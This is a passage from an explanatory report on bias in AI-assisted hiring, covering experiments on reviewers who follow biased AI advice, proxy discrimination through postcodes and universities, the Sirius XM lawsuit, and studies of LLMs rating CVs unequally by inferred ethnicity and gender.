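The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and got usable data from 528. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), which stayed the same for each participant. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped to disguise the purpose of the experiment and showed which participants were not paying attention.

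The experiment covered 16 occupations. Eight were high-status jobs paying $110,000 to $135,000 on average, such as nurse practitioner, and eight were low-status jobs paying $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper. Common American stereotypes associate White people with high-status jobs. ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could pick the four closest in quality for each job. The researchers then added names such as Gary O'Brien and affiliations such as being treasurer of an Asian student union.

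Participants did the task four times, first without advice and then with three kinds of simulated AI advice in random order. The advice appeared as a green tick or a red cross for each candidate. Neutral advice recommended one White candidate and one from the other group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured one group about three-quarters of the time, a rate the researchers took from three real language models that had ranked the same CVs.

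The biased advice matched stereotypes for some participants and contradicted them for others. These two categories don't quite fit the moderate advice, because the real models favoured White candidates for low-status jobs too. The table therefore sorts the advice by the group it favoured.

Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to give two places to one group and one to the other. The table shows how often White candidates got two places.

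| Advice | High-status: advice favoured White | High-status: participants favoured White | Low-status: advice favoured White | Low-status: participants favoured White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, for the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
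| Severe, for the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without advice or with neutral advice, participants chose the two groups about equally often, and the small differences could be due to chance. With moderate advice, they favoured each group about as often as the advice recommended it. With severe advice, they favoured the recommended group in 85% to 91% of scenarios.

The headline figure of 90% is the share of scenarios in which the favoured group got two of the three places, not the share of ticks that participants accepted. In the severe condition, a participant who accepted every tick still had to give the third place to a candidate with a cross. When severe advice favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, participants selected 95% of them for interview and 55% of the other candidates, an impact ratio of 0.58. The lowest ratio the design allowed was 0.5. Moderate advice produced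 a ratio of 0.71, which also fails the four-fifths rule. Without advice, the ratio was 0.99.

These results come from 1,526 of the original 2,300 scenarios. The researchers dropped 345 in which participants had picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the advice shown to the first wave of participants. The no-advice round always came first, but practice or boredom is unlikely to have contributed to the change afterwards, because the neutral advice came at a random point among the later rounds and gave much the same result as no advice.

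### The association test and the sceptics

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person sorts words, names or faces into categories. Someone who sorts faster when White faces and words like "capable" share a response key is presumed to associate the two.

Among participants who took the test first, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs was about 13% higher. In the comparison of White and Asian candidates, preference for Asian candidates in low-status jobs was lower by a similar amount. The University of Washington's announcement that "bias dropped 13%" is too strong, because the overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was. Wilson and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the test changed how closely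 people followed the software's advice, so it may have shifted their choices without making them more resistant to that advice.

The advice could still influence participants who thought poorly of it. When severely biased advice went against White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called the advice poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates than with no advice. Among participants who said the advice was unimportant, severely biased advice changed choices by only 4 points on average when it matched stereotypes, but by 49.3 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily than an unfamiliar one. That is plausible, but participants gave their opinions of the advice after making their choices, and the analysis was exploratory.

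### Confirmation bias or automation bias

If the participants had confirmation bias, advice that matched their beliefs should have changed their choices more than advice that contradicted those beliefs. For high-status jobs, severely biased advice moved their choices by 41 points from the no-advice figure when it matched the stereotype and by 40 when it contradicted it. For low-status jobs, such advice had a larger effect when it contradicted the stereotype, 43 points against 28, partly because there was more room for change in that direction.

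An individual participant may not hold a stereotype that is common in a country. But the researchers also measured each participant's own associations and stated beliefs about race and status. Neither helped to predict the choices, which points to automation bias.

The experiment is still an unusual case of automation bias, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) involves discounting information that contradicts the software. The CVs contained almost nothing that contradicted the advice, because the four candidates were about equally good. A participant who couldn't choose between them might reasonably have used the ticks to break the tie, but biased software breaks every tie in favour of the same group.

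Experiments on this question are easy to misread as showing confirmation bias, because people can agree more often with advice that matches their preference even if they give all advice the same weight. Suppose a manager choosing between an equally qualified man and woman picks the man 60% of the time, and a recommendation for either candidate raises that candidate's chance by 10 points. He then accepts 70% of the recommendations for men and 50% of those for women, although both kinds moved him by the same amount. He would show confirmation bias if the recommendations for women moved him less.

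To separate the two biases, an experiment would have to record what each reviewer thought of the candidates before any advice appeared. It would then randomly assign reviewers to receive advice that agreed with them, advice that disagreed, or no advice before they judged the candidates again. The group without advice is needed because some people change their minds anyway. The candidates should differ in quality and the advice should have a known accuracy, because ignoring advice that is usually wrong is not a bias. Some reviewers should get the same advice from a colleague, to show whether they defer to machines in particular or to advice in general.

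*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,403 students and human-resources employees judged whether CVs met a list of criteria, with advice that was right 75% of the time. In the experiment with human-resources employees, those without advice were right about 68% of the time. Correct advice raised this to 71%, and wrong advice lowered it to 56%. It made little difference whether the advice came from software or a human colleague, so some of what is called automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. Explaining the software's reasons with heatmaps or charts did not help people reject its mistakes.

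The people in this experiment also rejected a lot of good advice. They would have scored 75% by accepting everything the software recommended, but they scored about 68%, the same as people who received no advice.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany what kinds of applicant they favoured before having them choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Participants chose without AI, with an AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. They were about as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They somewhat favoured women when choosing without AI, but favoured men when using the discriminatory AI.

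Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the discriminatory AI more often when it shared their preferences. But they also found that those preferences affected choices equally with and without AI, as one would expect if people, like the manager above, simply add the advice to their own opinion.

Better evidence of confirmation bias comes from outside hiring. *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a mock predictive-policing system, found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Within hiring, Getahun, Shank and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* that a high AI score helped male candidates more than female ones, though they call their findings preliminary. Reviewers may well have both biases and show more confirmation bias when they start with a firm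 opinion.

### Reviewers who resist the software

The professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues often did not follow the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the AI. Such resistance can hurt the people that software is meant to help. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* describes another hiring experiment, in which participants were less likely to choose candidates of a foreign background if the AI recommended them. The researchers attributed this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software.

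Other reviewers partly correct a bias. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) showed 260 German speakers, most with no experience in human resources, applicants scored by a simulated algorithm. For half the participants, the algorithm scored applicants with Turkish names about 10% lower than equally qualified Germans. About 60% of the people who saw these scores did not report noticing the bias when asked, but they edited the scores more than people who saw unbiased ones. On average, their edits brought the two groups of applicants about six points closer on a 100-point scale, compared with under two points for the unbiased scores. People with more negative attitudes to Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias, which fits confirmation bias.

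The best evidence from real recruitment comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs for which Jobindex recruiters had looked for candidates to contact. For each way of choosing candidates, they divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected, much like an impact ratio. Contacting the candidates at the top of the AI's list without review would have given a ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the list and searched themselves reached 0.81, and those who looked at the list and then searched reached 0.85.

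Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the last two figures come from different jobs, and the AI may not have caused the improvement. A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79. The recruiters therefore removed some, but not all, of the software's skew.

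Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted more diverse shortlists, but this is hard to reconcile with Jobindex hiding candidates' names, photos and gender. The recruiters may instead have valued something in the women's CVs that the software underrated.

The Washington participants may have followed advice so much more closely than these reviewers for several reasons. They were online workers on a flat fee, with about a minute for each qualified CV and no stake in who got the job. The candidates were so similar that accepting the advice seemed to do no harm. Gaudeul and colleagues, by contrast, paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants did, and told them that the discriminatory AI took gender and nationality into account. Prior hiring experience made no difference in the Washington experiment, but few recruiters would see five short CVs written by ChatGPT,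 all from men and most naming the candidate's ethnic associations. The 90% figure is best read as what can happen when a hurried reviewer has little reason to prefer any candidate, a situation that does occur in real screening, though nobody knows how often.

### What a rule on human review can achieve

European law relies heavily on human review. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights. Suppose a manager at the insurer Nadia applied to must approve every rejection. If he spends a minute on her CV and accepts the software's recommendation to reject her, the result is the same as if nobody had reviewed her application. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues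 that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Telling reviewers to overrule the software more often might not improve hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who seemed to make more exceptions to a hiring test ended up with worse hires on average. The review recommends comparing people working alone with people using AI, and checking whether those using AI defer to it more for some groups than for others. An employer could run the same checks on its own reviewers. It would need to test the software and the reviewers together, because results can be unfair even with a fair model if managers overrule it mainly for candidates they dislike.

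Reviewers' decisions can also become the next model's training data. In 1,000 rounds like those for high-status jobs, reviewers would see 2,000 White candidates and 2,000 equally qualified candidates from another group, two of each per round. If they received advice moderately favouring White candidates and behaved like the Washington participants, they would select 1,750 of the White candidates and 1,250 of the others.

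Suppose the employer trains a new model on these decisions, with "selected" as the label. If the CVs reveal which group a candidate belongs to, the model will predict a selection rate of 87.5% for White candidates and 62.5% for the others. If it must recommend the best two of every four candidates, it will recommend both White candidates each time, as in the experiment's severe condition. Reviewers would then select about 1,904 White candidates and 1,096 others. A single round of retraining would have turned a moderate bias into a severe one, even though a person approved every decision.

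None of these experiments retrained a model in this way. However, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach warn that bias could grow when a model learns from reviewed decisions, and Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, warn of similar feedback loops. In this case every applicant has a label that appears to be an independent human judgement, whereas in selective feedback the results for rejected applicants are missing. If the employer then checks the model against the reviewers' decisions, the two will agree closely, partly because the reviewers had already seen the model's recommendations.

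An employer could avoid this by hiding the recommendation for a random sample of applications and using only the reviewers' decisions on that sample to train and test the model. Those decisions would still contain the reviewers' own biases, but not the software's.

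## The complaint against Sirius XM: postcode and university as stand-ins for race

In August 2025 Arshon Harper sued the American broadcaster Sirius XM Radio, alleging that its hiring software had used his schools, home zip code and work history as proxies for race. Harper is an African American man from Detroit with ten years' experience in IT. Schools, zip codes and work history are not protected characteristics, so his case depends on whether using them can have the same effect as using race.

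### About 150 applications

Harper applied for about 150 jobs at Sirius XM. The law firm newsletter Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026) reports that the company rejected him for every one, while National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Bias* (2025) reports that it rejected him for all but one. The difference is one application that led to an interview, after which Sirius XM turned him down, according to the software vendor FairNow's *SiriusXM sued for alleged AI hiring bias*.

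The employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) gives the fullest account of the complaint. Harper alleges that the iCIMS Applicant Tracking System, which Sirius XM used, scored applicants on data that can indicate race, carried over bias from past hiring decisions, and gave him low scores that ended his applications before the later stages. He claims both disparate treatment and disparate impact under Title VII and Section 1981, an older civil-rights law that covers intentional race discrimination. He wants to represent other Black applicants in a class action, and asks for damages and an order that Sirius XM stop using the software or change it substantially. He did not sue iCIMS.

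The docket on PacerMonitor (2025) shows that Sirius XM answered the complaint on 6 January 2026. The same day it filed a motion for judgment on the pleadings, which asks the judge to decide the case from the two sides' written claims and answers alone, before either has to produce evidence. The entries do not give the company's arguments. Harper, who started without a lawyer but soon found two, opposed the motion in February, and Sirius XM replied on 12 March. Up to then, the judge's only orders had concerned deadlines and the filing fee. In August 2026 Metz Lewis still described the case as in its early stages, with no factual findings.

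Harper complained to the EEOC in November 2024, before he sued. The agency told its offices to close all disparate-impact investigations by the end of September 2025, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), so people with similar complaints can now expect less help from it.

Harper filed three iCIMS documents with his opposition to the motion, including a guide to a product called AI Talent Explorer. The filing suggests that the two sides disagree about what the software does. An applicant tracking system can be little more than a database of applications, and Sirius XM may have used it without any AI scoring, which is what HireVue says happened at Intuit. Even if the software did score Harper, nothing public shows whether or how it weighs an applicant's school, zip code or work history.

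The number of rejections is weaker evidence than it seems. If a company interviews 5% of its applicants and the result of each application is independent, someone who applies 150 times has only about a 0.4% chance of getting no more than one interview. If the company interviews 1%, the chance is 56%. Harper's applications were probably not independent, because he sent the same work history to the same employer each time. Anything that counted against him once would tend to do so again, whether it was his zip code or a missing certificate. A long run of rejections may point to a common cause without identifying it.

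Someone could test Harper's claim by resubmitting his application with only the zip code changed, much as Collier changed one applicant's sex and race at St George's, or by comparing the scores of Black and white applicants with similar qualifications. Both tests require access to the software or its records, which Harper could demand if his case survives the motion.

### How a postcode can carry race

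A hypothetical example can show that the mechanism Harper alleges is possible, but not that it happened at Sirius XM. Suppose two equally qualified groups each have 500 applicants, and area X is home to 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Past recruiters hired 40% of group A and 20% of group B, regardless of where the applicants lived, so the recruiters' impact ratio for group B was 0.5. The employer deletes group membership from the records and trains a model on them, using area as the only input.

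| | Group A | Group B | Past hires | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area X | 100 | 400 | 40 + 80 = 120 | 24% |
| Elsewhere | 400 | 100 | 160 + 20 = 180 | 36% |

If the employer sets its cut-off at 30%, all applicants from area X fail and all others pass. This means 80% of group A and 20% of group B pass, an impact ratio of 0.25. That is half the ratio of the recruiters who discriminated openly, even though the model has no data on group membership.

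The cut-off, not the postcode alone, makes the disparity worse. It selects everyone from outside area X and no one from inside it, although their predicted chances differ by 12 percentage points. If the employer instead held a lottery in which people from area X had a 24% chance and everyone else had 36%, it would select 33.6% of group A and 26.4% of group B. The ratio would be 0.79, which is better than the recruiters' 0.5, because the area is an imperfect guide to group membership and so passes on only part of their bias.

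The model also shuts out the 100 members of group A in area X, who used to have a 40% chance of being hired and now have none. The 100 members of group B who live elsewhere all pass, because most people where they live belong to group A. Their success therefore doesn't show that the software ignores race, though an employer might cite it as proof.

When the recruiters' decisions depend only on the group, as they do here, a short formula gives the gap between the two predictions:

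gap = (*h*ₐ − *h*ᵦ) × (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

The first bracket is the difference between the hiring rates of groups A and B, here 0.40 − 0.20. The second is the difference between group A's share of residents elsewhere and its share in area X, here 0.80 − 0.20. Multiplying them gives a gap of 0.12. The gap would disappear if the recruiters had treated both groups alike, or if both areas had the same mix of residents. Postcode is therefore a harmful proxy in this example only because the labels are biased and the neighbourhoods are segregated.

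Even a slight bias in the recruiters' decisions can lead to a large disparity. Suppose they hired 31% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.97 that few auditors would question. The model would then predict hiring rates of 30.2% for area X and 30.8% elsewhere, and a cut-off between the two would again produce an impact ratio of 0.25. With 500 people in each area, random variation would usually hide such a small difference, but with about 50,000 in each, the model would detect it fairly reliably. A real model would also use many other features, so the postcode would mainly affect applicants close to the cut-off.

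### What two weak clues reveal together

Employers usually have more than one such clue. To combine them, write the chance that an applicant belongs to group B as odds, and multiply the odds by the strength of each clue:

final odds = starting odds × strength of clue 1 × strength of clue 2

A clue's strength is how many times as likely it is in group B as in group A. Living in area X has a strength of 4, because 80% is four times 20%. Suppose that 80% of group B and 20% of group A also went to one of a few local universities. Without any clues, the odds that someone is in group B are 1 to 1. Knowing the area raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and also knowing the university raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. Four weaker clues, each twice as likely in group B, would also raise the odds to 16 to 1.

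This calculation assumes that the clues are independent within each group, but home and university are often linked because many people study near where they grew up. If everyone in area X had gone to the local universities and nobody else had, the second clue would add nothing, and the figure would stay at 80%. The result also depends on the starting odds. If group B made up a tenth of applicants instead of half, the same two independent clues would raise the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, or only 64%.

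The model doesn't need to calculate these odds or guess anyone's race. It only fits its predictions to the past decisions, which were worse for people with both clues:

| Clues | Group A | Group B | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 320 | 20 | 38.8% |
| One of the two | 160 | 160 | 30.0% |
| Both | 20 | 320 | 21.2% |

If the employer has 340 interviews to offer, they will go to the people in the first row, who include 64% of group A and 4% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.06. If postcode were the only feature, the employer would have to choose 340 of the 500 people outside area X at random, and the expected ratio would be 0.25.

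A model that had group membership as a feature would predict 40% for group A and 20% for group B, so with a cut-off of 30% it would select nobody from group B. Deleting that feature helps somewhat while the remaining clues to group membership are weak, but each clue the employer adds can bring the results closer to those of the model that uses race directly.

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst described this problem in their 2016 article *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. They used the term "redundant encodings" for cases in which other data also indicate a person's membership of a protected group, so that deleting the protected characteristic does not remove the information. Anonymised CVs can have the same weakness, and the names of women's colleges similarly acted as a proxy for gender in Amazon's models.

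Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz took the argument further in their 2020 article *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They use the term proxy discrimination only when a neutral-looking practice is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it has a disparate impact. The postcode in the example fits this definition because it improves the model's predictions only by indicating group membership. Prince and Schwarcz argue that software will tend to find such proxies, even if nobody intends it, whenever a protected characteristic helps to predict the outcome but the software can use neither that characteristic nor a more direct measure of whatever makes it predictive.

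A more direct measure could help where a proxy stands in for a real skill that the employer has not tested. It would not help in the postcode example, where race predicts the label because the recruiters discriminated, so a more direct measure would capture only their prejudice.

### When the proxy is also a qualification

An employer that deleted every variable correlated with race would have very little left to judge applicants by, because schooling and work history nearly always correlate with race to some degree. If Harper's case proceeds far enough, Sirius XM could argue that schooling and work history are also ordinary reasons to hire someone.

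One check is whether the variable still predicts success among people of the same group. The postcode in the example fails this check because recruiters hired 40% of group A and 20% of group B in both areas. Once the group is known, the area doesn't help predict who was hired. A useful qualification would separate stronger from weaker candidates within each group.

Many variables both predict job performance and stand in for race. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B went to a selective university. Its graduates are better at the job, and recruiters hired them 10 percentage points more often than other applicants of the same group. The recruiters also discriminated against group B, hiring its members 20 percentage points less often than comparable applicants from group A.

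| | Group A | Group B | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective university | 250 people, 50% hired | 100 people, 30% hired | 44.3% |
| Other universities | 250 people, 40% hired | 400 people, 20% hired | 27.7% |

A model that knows only the university predicts a gap of 16.6 points. Ten of those points reflect how recruiters treated graduates of the selective university within each group. The other 6.6 come from the discrimination, because more of that university's graduates belong to group A. The employer could truthfully say that the university predicts performance, but the model would still give it too much weight.

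The employer could remove the extra 6.6 points by including group membership during training and then scoring every applicant as if they belonged to the same group. The gap would shrink to 10 points for everybody. The employer would need records of applicants' race, and a court might object that race had influenced the weights, even though two applicants with the same CV would always get the same score.

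The check also depends on what the label measures. If the recruiters preferred candidates from famous universities, those candidates would get more offers within each group, and university would pass the check even if those graduates were no better at the job. To avoid this, the label would have to measure something other than the recruiters' preferences, such as the results of a work test marked without names.

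Judging candidates by their university, like limiting career gaps, may be hard to justify if the employer could test the skill itself, even when the university predicts real performance. The insurer would learn more about Nadia's work by giving her a sample claim than by looking at which university she attended two decades ago. The subject of a degree is easier to defend as a criterion than the university's name, especially when the law requires that subject for the job, as in medicine.

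Commuting distance is different because it describes the applicant's circumstances, not their ability. An employer that worries people with long journeys will arrive late or leave sooner should give the model the travel time instead of the postcode. Two neighbourhoods may both be 40 minutes from the office but have quite different residents. A model given postcodes could score these neighbourhoods differently, which it could not do if it had only travel times.

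Travel time can still be a proxy where people live in segregated areas. Suppose 40% of group B and 10% of group A live more than an hour from an office, and the employer rejects everyone who lives that far away. If the applicants are otherwise alike, 60% of group B and 90% of group A pass, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. An office on the other side of the city might reverse the figures, so a vendor that sells one model to many employers cannot say which group the rule will hurt.

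Whether the rule's benefits outweigh this harm depends on how well distance predicts turnover. Suppose that 30% of employees with long commutes leave in their first year, compared with 20% of the others. For every 100 distant applicants the employer would otherwise have hired, it avoids 10 departures but turns away 70 people who would have stayed. The employer could instead tell applicants where and when they would have to work, and ask whether they could manage it. Some would be willing to move. The rule would have no purpose for a remote job.

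Because that question is a less harmful alternative, the rule might fail both the British proportionality test and the usual US disparate impact test. It would probably pass under the Office of Legal Counsel's narrower reading, because commuting is plausibly linked to the job. An unexplained penalty on certain zip codes might also pass if the employer could say that it reflected distance.

### Separating qualifications from names and addresses

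An impact ratio cannot show whether a tool favours one group because of its members' qualifications or their addresses. To separate the two, Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, divided the contents of a CV into qualifications (level of education and years of experience) and proxies (name and address), and estimated how much of the gap in scores came through each.

The method needs CVs from applicants whose sex and race are known, with details that are related as they are in real life. Real CVs rarely state race, and attaching invented names to a fixed CV removes the normal links between group, schooling and experience. Yu and colleagues therefore created 60,884 artificial CVs for five occupations. They took sex, race, age, state and level of education from American census survey data on employed people aged 18 to 44. They took typical years of experience from a second survey, and first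 names and surnames from official name records. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a CV.

They gave these CVs as text to four language models and as pictures to four models that can read images, with and without a synthetic photo of the applicant. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each model read a job description and scored the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100.

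The researchers then estimated what the average score would be if only some of the details changed. An invented example shows the calculation. Women's CVs average 70 points and men's average 76. If women kept all their usual details but the model otherwise treated them as men, they would average 71, so the direct effect of sex is 1 point. The other 5 points come through the details in the CV:

| Qualifications typical of | Names and addresses typical of | Average score |
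|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | 71 |
| Men | Women | 74 |
| Women | Men | 72 |
| Men | Men | 76 |

Changing the qualifications first adds 3 points (71 to 74), but changing them after the names and addresses adds 4 (72 to 76). The method takes the average, 3.5. Changing the names and addresses adds 1 point or 2, depending on the order, for an average of 1.5. The three effects, 1, 3.5 and 1.5, add up to the total gap of 6.

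Across both protected characteristics, Yu and colleagues tested 120 combinations of model, occupation and CV format. In 53 of them, sex or race affected scores both through qualifications and through names and addresses. These two effects sometimes worked in opposite directions, which would make the overall gap look smaller. In six combinations they roughly cancelled out, so an auditor who checked only the overall gap would have found nothing wrong.

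Another six combinations showed an effect only through qualifications, and six only through names and addresses. These counts are weak evidence that either pattern is real. The researchers counted an effect as significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, which would happen by chance in about 6 of 120 tests if there were no effect. The 53 combinations with both effects are far too many to be explained by chance. But with thousands of CVs for each occupation, even a difference too small to change many decisions could be significant.

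The most common finding, in 49 of the 80 combinations without a photo, was a direct effect, although the CVs did not state the applicant's sex or race. The researchers conclude that the models inferred these from other details and used them. But a model can only infer them from a proxy, such as a first name, so the "direct" effect must come from proxies that the analysis did not fully capture. One reason may be that the researchers merged categories with many possible values into broader groups to make their estimates more stable. If so, many of the 49 cases are also proxy discrimination, and counting only the six with an effect solely through names and addresses greatly understates how common it is.

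Adding a photo made the direct effect noticeably larger in 8 of 20 comparisons. This is easier to explain, because a photo often reveals an applicant's sex and apparent race.

The researchers describe any effect through names and addresses as unlawful, and effects through qualifications as potentially defensible. They acknowledge that this division depends on the law and the job. An address may matter for a job with a fixed workplace, and an employer has to justify the weight it gives to education. In the selective university example, their method would count the whole 16.6-point gap as an effect of qualifications, including the 6.6 points that came from discrimination. Years of experience can cause the same problem, since people who stopped work to raise children have less experience.

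*PopResume* also cannot test Harper's three alleged proxies. It records addresses only by state, so an applicant from Detroit and one from a mostly white suburb both count as living in Michigan. Its universities are fictional and chosen without regard to race, so their names don't indicate an applicant's race. It treats work experience, the third alleged proxy, as a legitimate qualification and measures it only in years.

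Yu and colleagues have not yet checked their estimates against a model with a known bias. They suggest building one to mark down certain names, for instance, and seeing whether their method recovers the penalty. A version of the study with real zip codes and universities would be closer to Harper's claim, but it would still describe only the models the researchers tested. To learn what happened to his applications, Harper needs the records held by Sirius XM and iCIMS.

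## The Singapore experiment: anonymised CVs that still reveal ethnicity and gender

Some employers delete names, photos and contact details from CVs before anyone assesses them. The details that remain may still stand in for race, as a postcode or a university can. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in Singapore, where about 74% of residents are Chinese, 13.5% Malay and 9% Indian. They gave the models nameless CVs that differed only in a few lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models nearly always identified the ethnic group and gender those lines suggested, and they rated some groups above others. It is harder to show that identifying the groups caused the differences in ratings.

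### One nurse in two versions

The researchers collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore, five for each of 20 occupations, and left out any that asked for a particular language or ethnicity. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one CV for each job, with small weaknesses so that scores had room to rise.

One job was for a nurse to assist surgeons in an operating theatre. The matching CV describes a nurse with an honours degree and two years on a hospital ward, but no previous job in an operating theatre. The researchers then wrote 40 versions of a short final section, five for each gender in four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and White). Here are two of them:

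| | Version for a Chinese man | Version for a Malay woman |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, Mandarin | English, Malay |
| Activities | Basketball team (captain) | Malay dance |
| Volunteering | Refereeing youth basketball | Teaching traditional dance to children |
| Hobbies | Basketball, English football | Performing at weddings |

The rest of the CV stayed the same, and a neutral version had no final section. Across 100 jobs, this made 4,000 variants and 100 neutral CVs. Eighteen LLMs judged them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

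### What a fair model would do

In the head-to-head test, a model read the job description, one variant and the neutral version of the same CV, then picked the stronger candidate or declared a tie. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Each pair was tested twice, with the order reversed the second time, because models can favour whichever CV comes first. If the added details have no bearing on the job, every group should average 0.5. No Chinese version was compared directly with a Malay one, so the test compares groups only through the neutral CV.

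In the shortlist test, the model scored all 41 CVs for a job separately, from 1 to 100. The researchers then calculated how often each group's CVs got the highest score, counting ties. A fair model would give all 41 the same score, so every group would have a rate of 100%. This standard is severe, because a model that gives one CV 71 and another 70 fails it even if the difference has nothing to do with ethnicity. The gap between the groups' rates is therefore more informative than how far each rate falls below 100%.

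### Which groups did better

This table shows how often each group's versions won the head-to-head test, averaged over the 18 models and both genders. The last row is the average of the other three, weighted by the number of jobs in each.

| | Chinese | White | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male occupations | 59% | 58% | 56% | 56% |
| Mostly female occupations | 64% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
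| Mixed occupations | 65% | 61% | 59% | 58% |
| All jobs | 63% | 60% | 59% | 58% |

Every group beat the neutral CV more than half the time, so the models tended to choose CVs with extra details of any kind. Of the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender, Chinese men ranked highest in both tests. Indian candidates did worst head to head, and Malay women came last in the shortlist test. Men's CVs ranked above women's in all four ethnic groups in the shortlist test, but only among Chinese and White candidates head to head.

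The gap between the best and worst of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the head-to-head test and 6.3 in the shortlist test. Averaged over both tests, it ranged from 3.1 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 12 for Gemma 3 12B. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted how large its gap was.

A six-point gap matters more when fewer candidates pass. The average top-score rate in the shortlist test was about 30%. If the best and worst groups were equally far from that average, their rates would be about 33% and 27%, giving an impact ratio of 0.81, which barely passes the four-fifths rule. The same gap around an average of 60% would give a ratio of 0.90.

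Some gap between the highest and lowest of eight groups will always appear by chance. But chance would not rank the groups similarly across models, and Tan and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement between the models' rankings. However, every model received the same five sets of details for each group, so the similar rankings may reflect those particular details rather than the groups themselves.

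In half the runs, the models had to write a two- or three-sentence rationale before giving a verdict or score. The average gap rose to 7.2 points in both tests. But the gap widened for nine models and narrowed for nine in the head-to-head test, and widened for ten and narrowed for eight in the shortlist test, which could easily be chance. Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias, and there is only weak evidence that it made the bias worse.

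### What the models could tell from the CVs

The researchers also asked models to name each candidate's ethnicity and gender. They graded the answers by F1, on which a perfect score is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (for the Malay group, the share of CVs labelled Malay that were Malay versions) and recall (the share of Malay versions labelled Malay), here averaged over the groups. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 on ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 on gender. Thirty-two professionals in Singapore did about as well, scoring 1.00 on ethnicity and 0.96 on gender.

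To find out which details gave candidates away, the researchers removed them one type at a time. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Details left in the CV | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

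A score of 0.130 means the model had almost no information about ethnicity, since answering "Chinese" every time would score 0.10. But the researchers removed languages last, after details such as mosque volunteering and Tamil poetry. The test therefore shows that languages are enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that they are necessary. Deleting only the language line probably wouldn't hide a candidate's ethnicity if the CV still mentioned the Malay Cultural Society.

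### Inferring ethnicity and using it

These F1 scores show that a model can infer ethnicity when asked to. The prompt included an instruction to guess from stereotypes, with the example of a rugby player who knows Italian and Spanish as a likely White man. A model that scores a nurse's CV gets no such instruction and may never infer the nurse's ethnicity.

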